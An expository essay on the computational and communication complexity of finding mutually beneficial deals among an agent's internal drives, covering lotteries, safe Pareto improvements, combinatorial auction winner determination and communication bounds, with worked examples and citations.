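With 60 yes-or-no features, this program has more than a billion billion variables, too many to write down. But every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. Here the dual's only variables are weights, one per drive, though it has a constraint for every plan. Solving it means finding the weights that minimize the largest weighted gain available from any plan.

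In the blocks example, the best weights are one half each. If B gives up blocks worth *s* for A's block, A gains *s* − 7 and B gains 7.5 − *s*. These gains average 0.25 for any *s*, and no other plan has a higher average. A lottery over plans can't average more than 0.25 either, so it can't give both drives more than that. The lottery in the table therefore gives the largest gain that both can have.

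A computer can solve the dual without listing all its constraints. It tries some weights, finds the plan with the highest weighted sum, and uses that plan to correct the weights. The ellipsoid method, a standard technique, keeps the number of rounds polynomial, and the final lottery needs only a manageable number of the plans found along the way. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to find the lottery that makes the worst-off agent's expected utility as high as possible, then the second-worst-off agent's, and so on. The paper proves that if weighted sums can be maximised quickly, this lottery can be found quickly too.

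Maximising the weighted sum therefore remains the hard part of the problem. With only one drive, a lottery can't help, because its average utility can't exceed that of the best plan in it. If that drive's utility depends on features in a complicated way, finding a better plan for it may be NP-hard. Diakonikolas and Yannakakis make a similar connection in *Succinct approximate convex Pareto curves*. They show that a computer can quickly build a compact approximation to the whole range of efficient lotteries exactly when it has a fast routine for optimising weighted sums.

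How hard it is to find such a deal depends on the drives' preferences. If each drive values a bundle at the sum of its items' values, giving each item to the drive with the highest weighted value for it maximises the weighted sum and takes almost no computation. If a shared budget limits which projects the agent can take on, a polynomial-time algorithm can still get as close to the maximum as desired. Hartman and colleagues report that if an extra item is worth less the more a drive already has, it is NP-hard to guarantee more than about 63 per cent of the best possible expected utility for the worst-off drive. The weighted sum can be even harder to maximise when drives want particular packages of items.

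Approximation is less useful for beating a status quo than these results might suggest. With equal weights, the status quo in the block example scores 36 and the best plan scores 36.5, so a method that guarantees 98 per cent of the best score could return the status quo itself. Hartman and colleagues assume that no utility is negative, and say it isn't clear what a percentage guarantee would mean for a mixture of positive and negative values. Gains and losses relative to a status quo are such a mixture. *Simultaneously Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Items Across Multiple Dimensions* (2026) includes a similar warning that an allocation can meet its approximation guarantee and still leave room for a Pareto improvement.

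### When there is nothing to find

An agent's drives may stay at the status quo because they haven't found a mutually beneficial deal or because none exists. An observer can't tell which just by watching the agent, and more computing power would help only if such a deal exists.

If lotteries are allowed, a set of positive weights can sometimes prove that no deal exists. Suppose no plan has a higher weighted sum than the status quo under those weights. A lottery that helped one drive and harmed none would have a higher weighted sum, so no such lottery can exist. The converse also holds, as it does for policies. According to *On the complexity of Pareto-optimal and envy-free lotteries* (2023), every efficient lottery has such weights. For committee elections, *Fractional Pareto-Optimality in Multiwinner Voting* (2026) gives a polynomial-time test of whether any lottery over committees would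 improve on a chosen committee. When none would, the test also yields weights that prove it. But where weighted sums are hard to maximise, checking a proposed set of weights is also hard.

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) study when a composite agent can benefit all its members. They represent what each member aims to bring about as a probability distribution over outcomes, and score an outcome by the logarithm of the probability the member gives it. They combine the members by logarithmic pooling, which raises each member's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales them to add up to 1. A member benefits if its average score is higher when outcomes are drawn from the pooled distribution than when they are drawn from its own.

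With only two outcomes, two members who disagree can never both benefit. If one gives the documentary a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.6, pooling with equal weights gives it about 0.71, which is worse for the member who gave it 0.8. With three or more outcomes, both can benefit. Suppose the drive for rest gives 0.79 to the documentary, 0.20 to an early night and 0.01 to a party, while the drive for company swaps the last two figures. The same pooling raises the documentary to about 0.90 and gives each of the others about 0.05. Each drive's average score rises from −0.554 to −0.528, because the outcome both like becomes more likely.

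For some groups of drives, no choice of weights benefits every member. The members also can't all benefit if the composite averages their probabilities, which amounts to picking one member at random and letting it decide. And a drive can benefit from joining a composite even though one of its own component drives loses. These are limits on which deals exist, so more searching can't overcome them.

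Lee and colleagues compare the composite with each member acting on its own distribution. The drives in the evening example share one body, so they have to compare the documentary with the sofa instead. Each drive could do better than the documentary if it alone chose how to spend the evening, but all of them prefer the documentary to the sofa. Their results therefore don't rule out a deal between drives that share one body.

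### When the drives don't know the status quo

So far, the drives have known what would happen without a deal. But if the alternative is a contest between them, they may disagree about who would win. Suppose two drives can each insist or give way. If only one insists, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both give way, they get 3 each, and if both insist, they get −9 each. If each expects to win, each will demand at least 5 from any settlement, and there may be no settlement that gives both that much.

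A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the contest that leaves every player better off however they would have played it. For example, the players could agree to replace each payoff *v* with 0.5*v* + 2.5. A payoff of 5 stays the same, 3 becomes 4, 1 becomes 3 and −9 becomes −2. The new contest has the same strategic structure as the old one, so the players can expect to play it the same way, and they don't need to agree on who would have won. They do need a way to produce the new payoffs, such as lotteries over outcomes or payments to each other.

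*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) analyzes how hard it is to decide whether such an improvement exists when the players can make various kinds of commitments. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds three further options: payments between players, payments to and from an outside party, and deliberately throwing utility away.

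| What the players can commit to | Deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists |
|---|---|
| Giving up some of their actions | NP-complete |
| New stakes, each a single existing outcome | Polynomial for a fixed number of players |
| New stakes, each a lottery over existing outcomes | Polynomial |
| Lotteries and throwing utility away | Polynomial, by linear programming |
| Lotteries and payments between players | Polynomial, by linear programming |

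If the players can also sell an outsider a lottery, meaning a bet on the game's outcome, an improvement exists in almost any game where their total payoff varies, as long as the buyer assigns every plausible outcome some probability. In the 2026 experiments, which used 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, adding payments made safe Pareto improvements much more common and more valuable than earlier methods did. That result may not carry over to drives, which have no obvious currency to pay each other in.

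Players may also have to reason from assumptions about how different games would turn out. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) prove that deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is coNP-complete if the assumptions can take any form. The problem becomes easy under a condition that most natural assumptions meet, such as the assumption that players ignore any option that is always worse than another.

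The polynomial running times are relative to the size of a table that lists every outcome of the game. For a contest over 60 yes-or-no features, that table would have more than a billion billion entries. Writing the game more compactly doesn't necessarily help. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that when the table omits zero entries, the version with single outcomes becomes NP-complete.

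## Choosing the best combination of package requests

The drives can find a good lottery quickly if they can quickly maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, but this maximisation is difficult when they want packages. A package is a set of hours or other resources that a drive values as a whole. For example, the curiosity drive may value a ten-week course highly but place almost no value on three weeks of it.

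Most research on this problem concerns combinatorial auctions, in which bidders can bid on bundles as well as single items. Choosing which bids to accept is called winner determination. In Lehmann, Müller and Sandholm's *The Winner Determination Problem*, the auctioneer seeks the highest total of accepted bids without selling any item twice. The same problem arises among drives if each bid is a package's value to a drive, multiplied by that drive's weight. The total is then the weighted sum of these values, and no drive pays anything.

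### Four hours and five requests

Suppose a person has four free hours and the drives make five requests.

| Request | Hours | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| Film | 1 and 2 | 6 |
| Class | 2 and 3 | 7 |
| Dinner | 3 and 4 | 6 |
| Nap | 1 | 2 |
| Book | 4 | 2 |

Repeatedly accepting the most valuable remaining request and discarding everything that clashes with it can miss the best combination. Here, this method selects the class, the nap and the book, for a total of 11, but the film and the dinner together score 12.

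To write the problem as an integer program, let each *x* be 1 if the agent accepts the request and 0 if it doesn't. The agent maximises

6*x*(film) + 7*x*(class) + 6*x*(dinner) + 2*x*(nap) + 2*x*(book)

subject to one limit for each hour:

- hour 1: *x*(film) + *x*(nap) ≤ 1
- hour 2: *x*(film) + *x*(class) ≤ 1
- hour 3: *x*(class) + *x*(dinner) ≤ 1
- hour 4: *x*(dinner) + *x*(book) ≤ 1

Any other case has the same form, with one variable per request and one limit per hour. If the variables could be fractions, the problem would be a linear program and therefore easy to solve. It is difficult because every *x* must be 0 or 1.

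The requirement doesn't slow the agent down in this example, because every request is for consecutive hours. The agent can work forward through the evening and record the best total so far. The best total for hour 1 alone is 2, from the nap. For the first two hours it is 6, from the film, and for the first three it is 9, from the nap and the class. For all four hours, the agent can leave the last hour empty and keep 9, add the book to the best total for the first three hours and get 11, or add the dinner to the best total for the first two hours and get 12. Sixty hours contain only 1,830 different runs of consecutive hours, so this method remains fast for much longer schedules.

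### Why the general case is hard

Working forward succeeds because the agent only has to remember how far it has got. If a request can combine Monday evening with Thursday evening, the agent also has to remember which of the later hours it has already promised, and the number of possibilities doubles with each hour. Lehmann and colleagues describe a method that finds the best total for every set of hours, starting with the smallest sets, and takes about 3^*m* steps for *m* hours. For a waking day of 16 hours, that is about 43 million steps, or 43 seconds at a million steps a second. A single day planned by the hour is therefore manageable even with thousands of requests, but a week of 112 waking hours would take about 3 × 10^53 steps.

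A fractional solution can overstate what the agent can achieve. Suppose there are five requests, each worth 1, for hours 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5, and 5 and 1. Each request shares an hour with two others, so the agent can accept at most two. The linear program would accept half of each, for a total of 2.5. A lottery over plans can't achieve this total, because every plan satisfies at most two requests. If it gives every request the same probability, that probability can be at most two fifths. Without the request for hours 5 and 1, every package would consist of consecutive hours, and the linear program would have a whole-number solution as good as any fractional one.

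Winner determination is NP-hard because it is the same problem as weighted set packing, in which the goal is to choose non-overlapping sets with the greatest total weight. Each element of a set-packing problem becomes an hour, and each set becomes a request for the hours it contains. If every request is worth 1, the agent can reach a total of *k* exactly when the collection contains *k* sets that don't overlap. Michael Rothkopf, Aleksandar Pekeč and Ronald Harstad used this connection in 1998 to show that the problem stays NP-complete even when every request is worth 1 and covers at most three items, according to Lehmann and colleagues.

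Lehmann and colleagues also show that requests can encode any pattern of clashes between pairs. For each pair of incompatible projects, they create one hour that both need. The best set of requests is then the largest set of compatible projects. Finding it can be hard even though no more than two projects need the same hour.

Choosing the best combination is easy when packages contain at most two items and the drives' requests are independent, because it amounts to pairing up items, for which fast methods exist. But if each drive wants only one of its requests granted, the problem is NP-complete again, because this limit acts like a third item included in all of that drive's requests.

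### How much of the best total an agent can guarantee

*Algorithm for optimal winner determination in combinatorial auctions* (Sandholm, 2002) proved that when packages may be of any size, no fast method can guarantee much more than 1/√*m* of the best total for *m* items, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. A simple rule comes close to this limit by ranking requests by their value divided by the square root of the number of items they contain, then accepting them in that order and skipping any that clash with those already accepted. With 100 hours, it guarantees a tenth of the best total. In the four-hour example, it still accepts the class first and gets 11 out of a possible 12, so its typical performance may be far better than its guarantee.

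Smaller packages allow better guarantees. If every package contains at most *k* items, accepting the most valuable request first secures at least 1/*k* of the best total. The guarantee can't be higher because, when *k* is 3, for example, one request worth 10 might block three worth 9.9 each. *Improved Approximation for Weighted k-Set Packing via a Simple Two-Phase Approach* (Taziki and Zenklusen, 2026) raised the guarantee to about 2.4/*k* for large *k*. Its method builds a first selection from groups of requests with similar values, then looks for exchanges that replace one accepted request with several it was blocking, so that the value of the removed request is lost only once.

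Such improvements have a limit. *Asymptotically Optimal Hardness for k-Set Packing and k-Matroid Intersection* (Lee, Svensson and Thiery, 2024) proves that for large *k*, no fast method can guarantee more than about 12/*k*, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-complete problems quickly. Taziki and Zenklusen report that a later result by Dor Minzer and Kai Zhe Zheng lowers this limit to about 8/*k*. The best possible guarantee for large packages is therefore known to within a factor of about three and a half.

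For packages of at most three items, Tong and Xu's *Breaking the √3 Barrier for Maximum Weighted 3-Set Packing* guaranteed 59 per cent of the best total in October 2026. In November, *A (3/2+ε)-Approximation for Weighted 3-Set Packing* raised the guarantee to as close to two thirds as desired. Tong and Xu cite a proof that guaranteeing more than about 99 per cent is NP-hard, which doesn't rule out large improvements on two thirds.

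Lehmann and colleagues think even a guarantee of at least half the best total is of little use in real auctions. It may be even less useful for drives, because a plan for drives has to beat the status quo.

### Preferences that make the choice easy

The choice is easy when the drives value every hour separately, but this suits only drives for which an hour's value doesn't depend on what happens in the hour before or after. If each drive benefits from only one hour, the agent must find the best matching of drives to hours, which takes a little more computation. If the hours are interchangeable and each extra hour is worth less to a drive than the last, the agent can list what every drive would gain from its first hour, second hour and so on, and accept the largest gains until it runs out of hours.

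Even when each request is for a single hour, small additions to the problem can make it hard to choose the best combination. Lehmann and colleagues report that the problem becomes NP-complete if there is a limit on how many bidders may win anything. It is also NP-hard with two bidders if each bidder's total value is the sum of its items' values up to a ceiling. Suppose four blocks of time are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to the drive for curiosity. Each is worth twice as much to the drive for rest, but rest's total is capped at 14. If rest could get blocks worth exactly 7 to curiosity, rest would get 14 and curiosity would keep 22, for a total of 36. No combination of blocks adds up to 7, so the best achievable total is 35, for example by giving rest the 8-block.

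Choosing the best combination of package requests is the subset-sum problem again, so it is hard only when the values are very precise, but in this case a lottery can't raise the total.

Both drives in this example have diminishing returns, meaning that an extra item is never worth more to a drive when it already has other items. Lehmann and colleagues prove that the agent can then get at least half of the best total by repeatedly making whichever single assignment adds the most value. In the example, this rule could give the rest drive either the 8-block or the 13-block first, since both take it to its ceiling of 14. If the agent chooses the 13-block, the total is only 30.

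A stricter condition, gross substitutes, makes an exact solution fast to compute. Under this condition, when the prices of some items rise, a buyer still wants the items it had chosen whose prices haven't changed. A drive that values two hours at 6 together, and at nothing separately, breaks this condition. If each hour costs 2, it wants both, but if the price of the first rises to 5, it wants neither, even though the second still costs 2.

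Under gross substitutes, an agent can find the best allocation with a procedure from the economists Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford. As *When Are Welfare Guarantees Robust?* (2016) explains, one party at a time adds the items it wants to those it already holds, paying slightly more than the current price for each new item. When nobody wants to add anything, the allocation is close to the best one, and smaller price steps bring it closer. *Computing Walrasian Equilibria* (Paes Leme and Wong, 2015) gives a faster method, with work that grows roughly as the cube of the number of goods when the number of buyers is fixed. For drives, the prices would only be numbers used in the calculation. Gross substitutes is a demanding condition, though, because it rules out a drive that wants the lecture only if a friend comes too.

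Choosing the best combination of requests for consecutive hours is easy only if the values of a drive's requests can be added together. Suppose the film and the dinner both come from the drive for company, which wants only one of them. The plan worth 12 is then unavailable, and the best total is 11. When each drive names three possible times and wants only one, even deciding whether every drive can get one of its times is NP-complete. This case is realistic, since a person may want one nap and not mind when it is.

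Nested packages also allow a quick solution. Suppose requests are only for single sessions, whole days or the whole weekend. If Saturday morning and afternoon are worth 3 and 4 separately but 6 as a package, the agent should split the day and get 7. With Sunday worth 5, the two days add up to 12, so a request for the whole weekend wins if it is worth 13. The agent works upwards, comparing each package with the best use of its parts. The same idea extends to any items that form a tree, provided each request is for a connected piece of it. Drives would fit this pattern if their plans followed the calendar, but a weekly class doesn't fit because it takes one evening from each of several weeks.

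### When every drive must give something up

Each drive already has something to lose under the status quo, whereas in an auction the auctioneer starts with all the items. A combinatorial exchange, in which the parties offer packages as well as request them, is a better model in this respect. Sandholm and Suri's *Improved Algorithms for Optimal Winner Determination in Combinatorial Auctions and Generalizations* extended winner determination to such exchanges.

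For example, the drive for rest might give up Friday and Saturday evenings in return for all of Sunday. The drive for company controls Sunday morning and would swap it for Friday evening. Curiosity controls Sunday afternoon and would swap it for Saturday evening. These swaps are possible only if all three are accepted. In the integer program, the limit for each period now prevents the accepted swaps from taking it more often than they give it up.

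If the drives propose only swaps that benefit them, any compatible set of swaps is a Pareto improvement, so the agent doesn't have to check separately that each drive does at least as well as under the status quo. But finding any such set can be hard. Suppose the drive for rest will give up 30 evenings, but only all together and only in exchange for ten free mornings. Many other drives each offer one morning for three particular evenings. A deal requires ten offers that use all 30 evenings without overlapping. If the numbers of evenings, mornings and offers can grow, deciding whether such a deal exists is an NP-complete version of set packing, even though each offer is simple.

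In an auction, the agent can always get a fraction of the best total by accepting one request, but in the exchange it may have to solve the whole problem to gain anything. Approximation doesn't avoid this difficulty, because a fast method that guaranteed even a millionth of the best gain would have to find some gain whenever one existed, and so would solve the NP-complete problem. Choosing the outcome by lottery could relax the drives' conditions, because a drive might give up its morning for nothing in one outcome and be compensated in another. But to find the right lottery, the agent would again have to maximise weighted sums over packages.

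The difficulty also depends on free disposal, the assumption that items may go unused without penalty. In the four-hour example, the agent could leave an hour empty. If it had to fill every hour exactly once, its only choices would be the film and the dinner, or the nap, the class and the book. With many hours and packages, deciding whether any set of packages fills every hour exactly once is NP-complete. Tuomas Sandholm, Subhash Suri, Andrew Gilpin and David Levine proved in 2002 that finding a feasible solution for a combinatorial exchange is NP-complete.

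Free disposal fails for drives when something has to be done with every item. A person may be able to leave an hour idle, but if they have a dog, one of their drives has to take on walking it. Such chores are easier to assign if doing one twice does no harm. Suppose the agent must cover a list of chores at the lowest total cost, using offers that each cover several. It can repeatedly accept the offer with the lowest cost per chore still uncovered until every chore is covered. For ten chores, the total cost is at most 2.93 times the minimum. Finding the exact minimum is still NP-hard, but allowing overlaps makes a reasonable approximation possible.

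### Deals that affect everyone

Models of auctions and exchanges usually assume that each party cares only about its own package, as Krysta, Michalak and colleagues (2010) note in *Combinatorial Auctions with Externalities*. This assumption often fails for drives. For example, if the drive for company gets Saturday evening, a quiet dinner would serve the drive for rest better than a party.

An externality is an effect of a decision on someone who doesn't make it. In *Expressive Negotiation in Settings with Externalities*, Conitzer and Sandholm model a negotiation in which each party controls one or more variables, such as how much pollution a factory avoids. Every variable starts at 0, and raising one is a concession that never benefits the party making it. An agreement is acceptable if it leaves nobody worse off than when all the variables are 0. They ask whether any acceptable agreement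 changes something that matters.

| Kind of negotiation | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| One concession per party, which may help some parties and hurt others | NP-complete to find any agreement |
| Two concessions per party, which never hurt anyone else | NP-complete to find any agreement |
| Two parties with many concessions, which never hurt the other party | NP-complete to find any agreement |
| One concession per party, which never hurts anyone else | Fast to find the largest agreement, but NP-complete to find the best total |
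| Separate effects, with diminishing benefits and rising costs | Fast to find the best total |

The numbers in the subset-sum example can also produce the case with two drives. Suppose that if the agent left the party early, its drive for company would lose 7 and its drive for rest would gain 7. In return, rest could make any combination of four concessions, in which it would lose 3, 5, 8 and 13 and company would gain the same amounts. As before, only a combination worth exactly 7 would satisfy both drives, and none exists.

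The fast method for one concession per party starts by assuming that each party might make its largest concession. It then rules out any concession that a party would reject even if all the others conceded as much as they still could. Suppose three drives, rest, company and curiosity, can each concede 0, 1 or 2 hours. Each loses 1 by conceding one hour. Rest loses 6 by conceding two hours, while company and curiosity each lose 3. Rest gains 1 for each hour that company or curiosity concedes, company gains 2 for each hour that rest concedes, and curiosity gains 2 for each hour that company concedes.

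| | Rest's limit | Company's limit | Curiosity's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After round 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| After round 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After round 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rest can gain at most 4 from the other drives' concessions but would lose 6 by conceding two hours, so its limit falls to one hour. Company can then gain only 2, which is less than the 3 it would lose, so its limit falls too. Curiosity's limit then falls for the same reason. At one hour each, every drive gains 2 and loses 1, so the process stops with a deal that benefits them all.

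This works because taking each party's larger concession from any two acceptable agreements produces another acceptable agreement. Each party concedes no more than it did in one of the original agreements, and the others concede at least as much as they did in that agreement. The argument fails if a drive controls two concessions, because the combined agreement might require both when the drive could accept only one.

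Conitzer and Sandholm's hardness results for agreements without lotteries hold even when each drive's utility is a sum of separate effects, one for each concession. These cases become easy if the drives can randomise. Each drive's expected utility is then a weighted total of the probabilities of the various concessions, so a linear program can find the best acceptable lottery. The program needs only a few variables per concession, because when the effects are separate, it doesn't matter how the draws for different concessions are linked. The results are therefore a weaker obstacle for drives that can agree to lotteries, since the hard cases for them are those in which concessions interact.

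### One plan for all the drives

Drives that share a joint plan don't fit any of these models perfectly. Winner determination treats an hour spent on company as unavailable for rest, but watching a quiet documentary with a friend can serve both. If both drives requested it, an auction would treat their requests as competing. Conitzer and Sandholm's model allows for such shared effects, but it assumes that each party controls its own variables, and no drive has sole control of, for example, the person's legs.

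The model fits better if the activities, rather than the drives, are the competing requests. Each activity occupies certain hours, and its value is the weighted sum of its value to each drive. If the activities don't affect each other's value, choosing the best schedule is again a winner determination problem, so the hardness results and the fast methods for consecutive hours and nested packages still apply.

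When activities affect each other, the amount of computation needed to find the best plan depends on the pattern of interactions. Suppose the value of each hour depends only on what the person does then and in the hour before. With ten possible activities an hour, there are 10^60 plans for 60 hours. But the agent can work forward hour by hour, keeping only the best plan so far that ends in each activity, which takes about 5,900 comparisons. A similar method works when the interactions form a branching tree.

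Combining drives can destroy a pattern of interactions that makes the best schedule easy to find. The value of a schedule for rest may depend only on how each hour follows the one before it, because a late night makes an early start worse. Its value for curiosity may depend only on how the same hour is used on successive days, because a course needs regular sessions. An agent with either drive alone could find its best schedule quickly. With both drives, the interactions form a grid of hours and days, and finding the best compromise is NP-hard in general for large grids.

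## How much drives must tell one another

The problem of choosing among package requests assumes that one decision-maker can see them all. If each drive's preferences are stored only in that drive, the drives must also exchange enough information to pick a plan. This can take an enormous number of messages, even if every drive can compute anything instantly.

A communication protocol specifies which drive sends a message at each step and how that message depends on the drive's preferences and the earlier messages. It ends by outputting a joint plan. The amount of communication it requires is the number of bits, or yes-or-no answers, that the drives exchange in the worst case.

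Suppose an outsider who knows every drive's preferences announces a plan with some supporting evidence, and each drive accepts or rejects the announcement by consulting only its own preferences. If acceptance by all the drives proves that the plan is efficient, they have verified it. Verifying an efficient plan never takes more communication than finding one, because the outsider could announce the whole conversation the drives would have had to find it, and each drive could check its own part. A lower bound on the communication needed for verification therefore also applies to finding.

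In this research, an efficient allocation is one with the highest total value, which for drives means the highest weighted sum under weights they have already fixed. Without fixed weights, the drives could stop communicating as soon as one of them announced its favourite plan.

### Prices as messages

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that market prices summarise knowledge that is too scattered and bulky to send to a central planner. Leonid Hurwicz, followed by Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, formalised this idea. They studied economies with divisible goods in which, roughly, people prefer balanced mixtures to extremes. They showed that no mechanism in a broad class could verify an efficient allocation with less communication than announcing one price per good. Their results didn't cover indivisible goods, such as an evening that only one drive can have.

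Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, extended the idea to indivisible goods. They proved that any protocol that finds an allocation with the highest total value also reveals prices that support it. Prices support an allocation if no drive would prefer another package at those prices and no other allocation would raise more revenue. The prices may differ between drives, and a package may cost more or less than its items priced separately.

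In the simplest case, two drives, rest and company, both want a single evening, which is worth 3 to rest and 5 to company. Suppose they exchange some messages and company gets the evening. Each drive might have sent the same messages with a different value. If rest could have sent its messages with a value of 4.5, and company could have sent its messages with a value of 4.2, then drives with those two values would have had the same conversation, and company would have got the evening even though rest valued it more. A correct protocol must rule this out, so the messages must establish a price, which is a number no lower than rest's value and no higher than company's, even if neither drive mentions it.

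The proof for packages works the same way. The price of a package to a drive is the most the drive could gain, given the messages it sent, by swapping its assigned package for that one.

### Why two drives may need a billion prices

There are 2^*L* − 1 non-empty packages of *L* items. Nisan and Segal prove that if preferences are unrestricted, there must be a supporting price for every package. For 30 separate hours, that makes 1,073,741,823 prices, compared with 30 if each hour could be priced separately. Finding the best split between two honest drives takes at least as much communication as one drive describing its preferences in full.

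An example with only two evenings shows why. In each cell below, the first number is the value to the rest drive of what it gets, and the second is the value to the company drive of what remains.

| Rest gets | Case 1 | Case 2 | Rest from 1, company from 2 | Rest from 2, company from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 + 6 = 6 | 0 + 6 = 6 | 0 + 6 = 6 | 0 + 6 = 6 |
| Friday | 1 + 5 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
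| Saturday | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Both | 6 + 0 = 6 | 6 + 0 = 6 | 6 + 0 = 6 | 6 + 0 = 6 |

In cases 1 and 2, every split is worth 6, so any answer is correct. If the drives exchanged the same messages in both cases and so chose the same split, they would do the same in the two mixed cases, because each drive sees only its own values and the messages. But no split is correct in both mixed cases, because giving Friday to rest is the only correct answer in the last column and the only wrong answer in the column before it. The messages in cases 1 and 2 must therefore differ.

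The trick works for any preferences the rest drive might have. Suppose the company drive values each package at what everything is worth to the rest drive, minus what the leftovers are worth to the rest drive. Lahaie and Dixit (2008) call this the dual valuation in *Communication Complexity of Auctions*. It gives every split the same total value, and no two of these matched pairs of preferences can produce the same conversation. There must therefore be at least as many possible conversations as possible preferences for the rest drive.

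Even very crude preferences can take a lot of communication. If each drive values every package at either 0 or 1, Nisan and Segal's bound for 40 items is about 138 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes, which they put at 164 years of continuous typing. Drives could communicate much faster than a person types. A link carrying a billion bits a second would finish in under three minutes, but it would need nearly four years for 60 items and about 12 million billion years for 112 items, one for each waking hour of a week.

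These bounds would hold even if P equalled NP, because a fast way to choose among package requests wouldn't reduce the number of bits needed to state them.

### Improving on the status quo

A high total doesn't guarantee that every drive gains, but a similar construction shows that finding a Pareto improvement can take just as much communication. Suppose rest has all 40 free hours. Each drive is content with any package of more than 20 hours and not content with any package of fewer than 20. Among packages of exactly 20 hours, each drive is content only with those on its own list. Rest is content under the status quo and company isn't, so the only possible improvement is a split that gives each drive a 20-hour package on its list.

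Harsha and Balaji (2011) explain in *Applications to auctions and linear programming* that looking for such a split amounts to deciding whether two long lists share an entry. The drives must exchange a number of bits proportional to the number of 20-hour packages, even if they may choose their messages at random. A lottery over plans doesn't help either, because rest would have to be satisfied in every outcome to keep its current average. Company could therefore gain only if some outcome satisfied both drives.

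Two bits are enough for the drives to confirm that a proposed split is suitable, but confirming that no suitable split exists takes about 138 billion bits. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), exponential bounds of this kind hold for verification with any fixed number of players and apply "even to players who cooperate perfectly".

### Settling for a good total

In the 40-hour example, giving everything to one drive achieves a total of 1 when the best might be 2. A protocol that always achieved more than half the best total would therefore solve the whole problem. With *N* drives, giving everything to the drive that values it most achieves at least 1/*N* of the best total. Nisan and Segal prove that guaranteeing more than that takes exponential communication when *N* is well below the square root of the number of items.

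The difficulty extends beyond rare worst cases. Nisan and Segal show that, for some probability distributions over preferences, beating 1/*N* on average takes exponential communication on average. They don't claim that these distributions are realistic, and the distributions may make the drives' preferences correlated. A weaker result covers two drives with independent preferences, for which securing 99.5 per cent of the best average total can still take a prohibitive amount of communication.

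Restricting the preferences helps less than one might expect. *Complement-Free Couples Must Communicate* (Ezra, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) collects the results for two parties and adds a new one for subadditive preferences, under which a package is never worth more than the sum of its parts.

| Preferences of the two drives | Share of the best total that modest communication can guarantee | Share that it can't beat |
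|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Subadditive | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Best of several additive valuations | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Diminishing returns | 13/17 | 17/18 |

For subadditive preferences, the drives can match the guarantee of one half without communicating, by tossing a coin for everything. Ezra and colleagues prove that, for *m* items, guaranteeing more than 1/2 + 6/log₂ *m* requires communication that grows exponentially with the square root of *m*. But that expression is at least 1 until *m* exceeds 4,096, so the theorem gives no useful limit for a week planned by the hour.

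When drives have diminishing returns, finding the exact best split still takes exponential communication, as does guaranteeing all but 1/(2*L*) of the best total. Assigning items one at a time to whichever drive would gain most guarantees half of the best total, and takes only 80 numbers for 40 hours and two drives. Under the stricter condition of gross substitutes, one price per item is enough to support the best split.

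Drives can reduce their communication most when the items are interchangeable. With 1,000 identical half-hours, an exact solution still needs 1,000 numbers. But if two drives whose values lie between 0 and 1 round them to the nearest tenth, each only has to report the quantities at which its rounded value goes up. There are at most ten such steps, and each quantity takes about 10 bits, so the report is about 100 bits long. The split falls short of the best total by at most 0.2. Rounding to hundredths cuts the possible loss to 0.02 and takes about 1,000 bits. For any fixed accuracy, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the number of items.

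### One round or several

Hurwicz noticed a trade-off between the length of messages and the number of exchanges. A central planner needs long reports but finishes after two exchanges, whereas a market uses short messages but may need many exchanges. Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren (2013), in *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction*, showed how much less communication is needed when more exchanges are allowed.

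Their simplest setting has *n* players and *n* goods. Each player wants one good from a private list, and the aim is to satisfy as many players as possible. Suppose there are 10,000 players, and each player's list has 100 goods drawn from the same 200 popular ones, plus one good from the other 9,800. Players can't tell which of their goods are popular. If everyone names a random good from their list, only about 100 players name their unpopular one. The rest compete for the 200 popular goods, so about 300 players get a good they want.

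By the second round, the popular goods have gone, so each remaining player names the one good left on their list. About 6,400 players now have something they want, which is close to the maximum. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that no single-round protocol with short messages can stay close to the maximum as the numbers grow. With *k* rounds, a simple random protocol satisfies at least about 1/*n*^(1/(*k*+1)) of the number of players that the best matching would.

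They found a similar gap for packages under subadditive preferences. In a single round, the players can't guarantee much more than 1/*m*^(1/4) of the best total for *m* items without exponentially long messages. With many rounds, the players can guarantee half of the best total with messages of manageable length. In *Combinatorial Auctions Do Need Modest Interaction*, Assadi (2017) proved that guaranteeing any constant share takes at least about log *m*/log log *m* rounds.

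Random choices can also reduce the number of rounds, because they stop the players from all asking for the same good. *Bipartite Matching with Few Rounds of Demand Queries* (Mehra, Mukhopadhyay and Shah, 2026) studies matching protocols that ask each player for their first acceptable good in a given order. With roughly *n* such questions per round, a randomised protocol needs about log *n*/log log *n* rounds to secure a constant share, while a deterministic one needs about √*n*.

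All these savings are largest when an agent has many drives. Five drives can secure a fifth of the best total in one round, with each reporting a single number, so an agent with few drives has less to gain from further rounds.

### When short messages are enough

Traders with simple preferences need little communication. In *Market tallies* (Vaccari, 2026), each seller has one good of a certain quality, and each buyer has one of a few types. Before the traders report their qualities and types, an independent source announces a statistic about the market, and trade goes ahead only if the reports match it. With *K* qualities and *L* buyer types, max{*K*, *L*} possible announcements are enough to expose any single false report, however many traders there are. With two of each, the source only has to announce whether the number of high-quality sellers plus the number of high-value buyers is odd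 or even.

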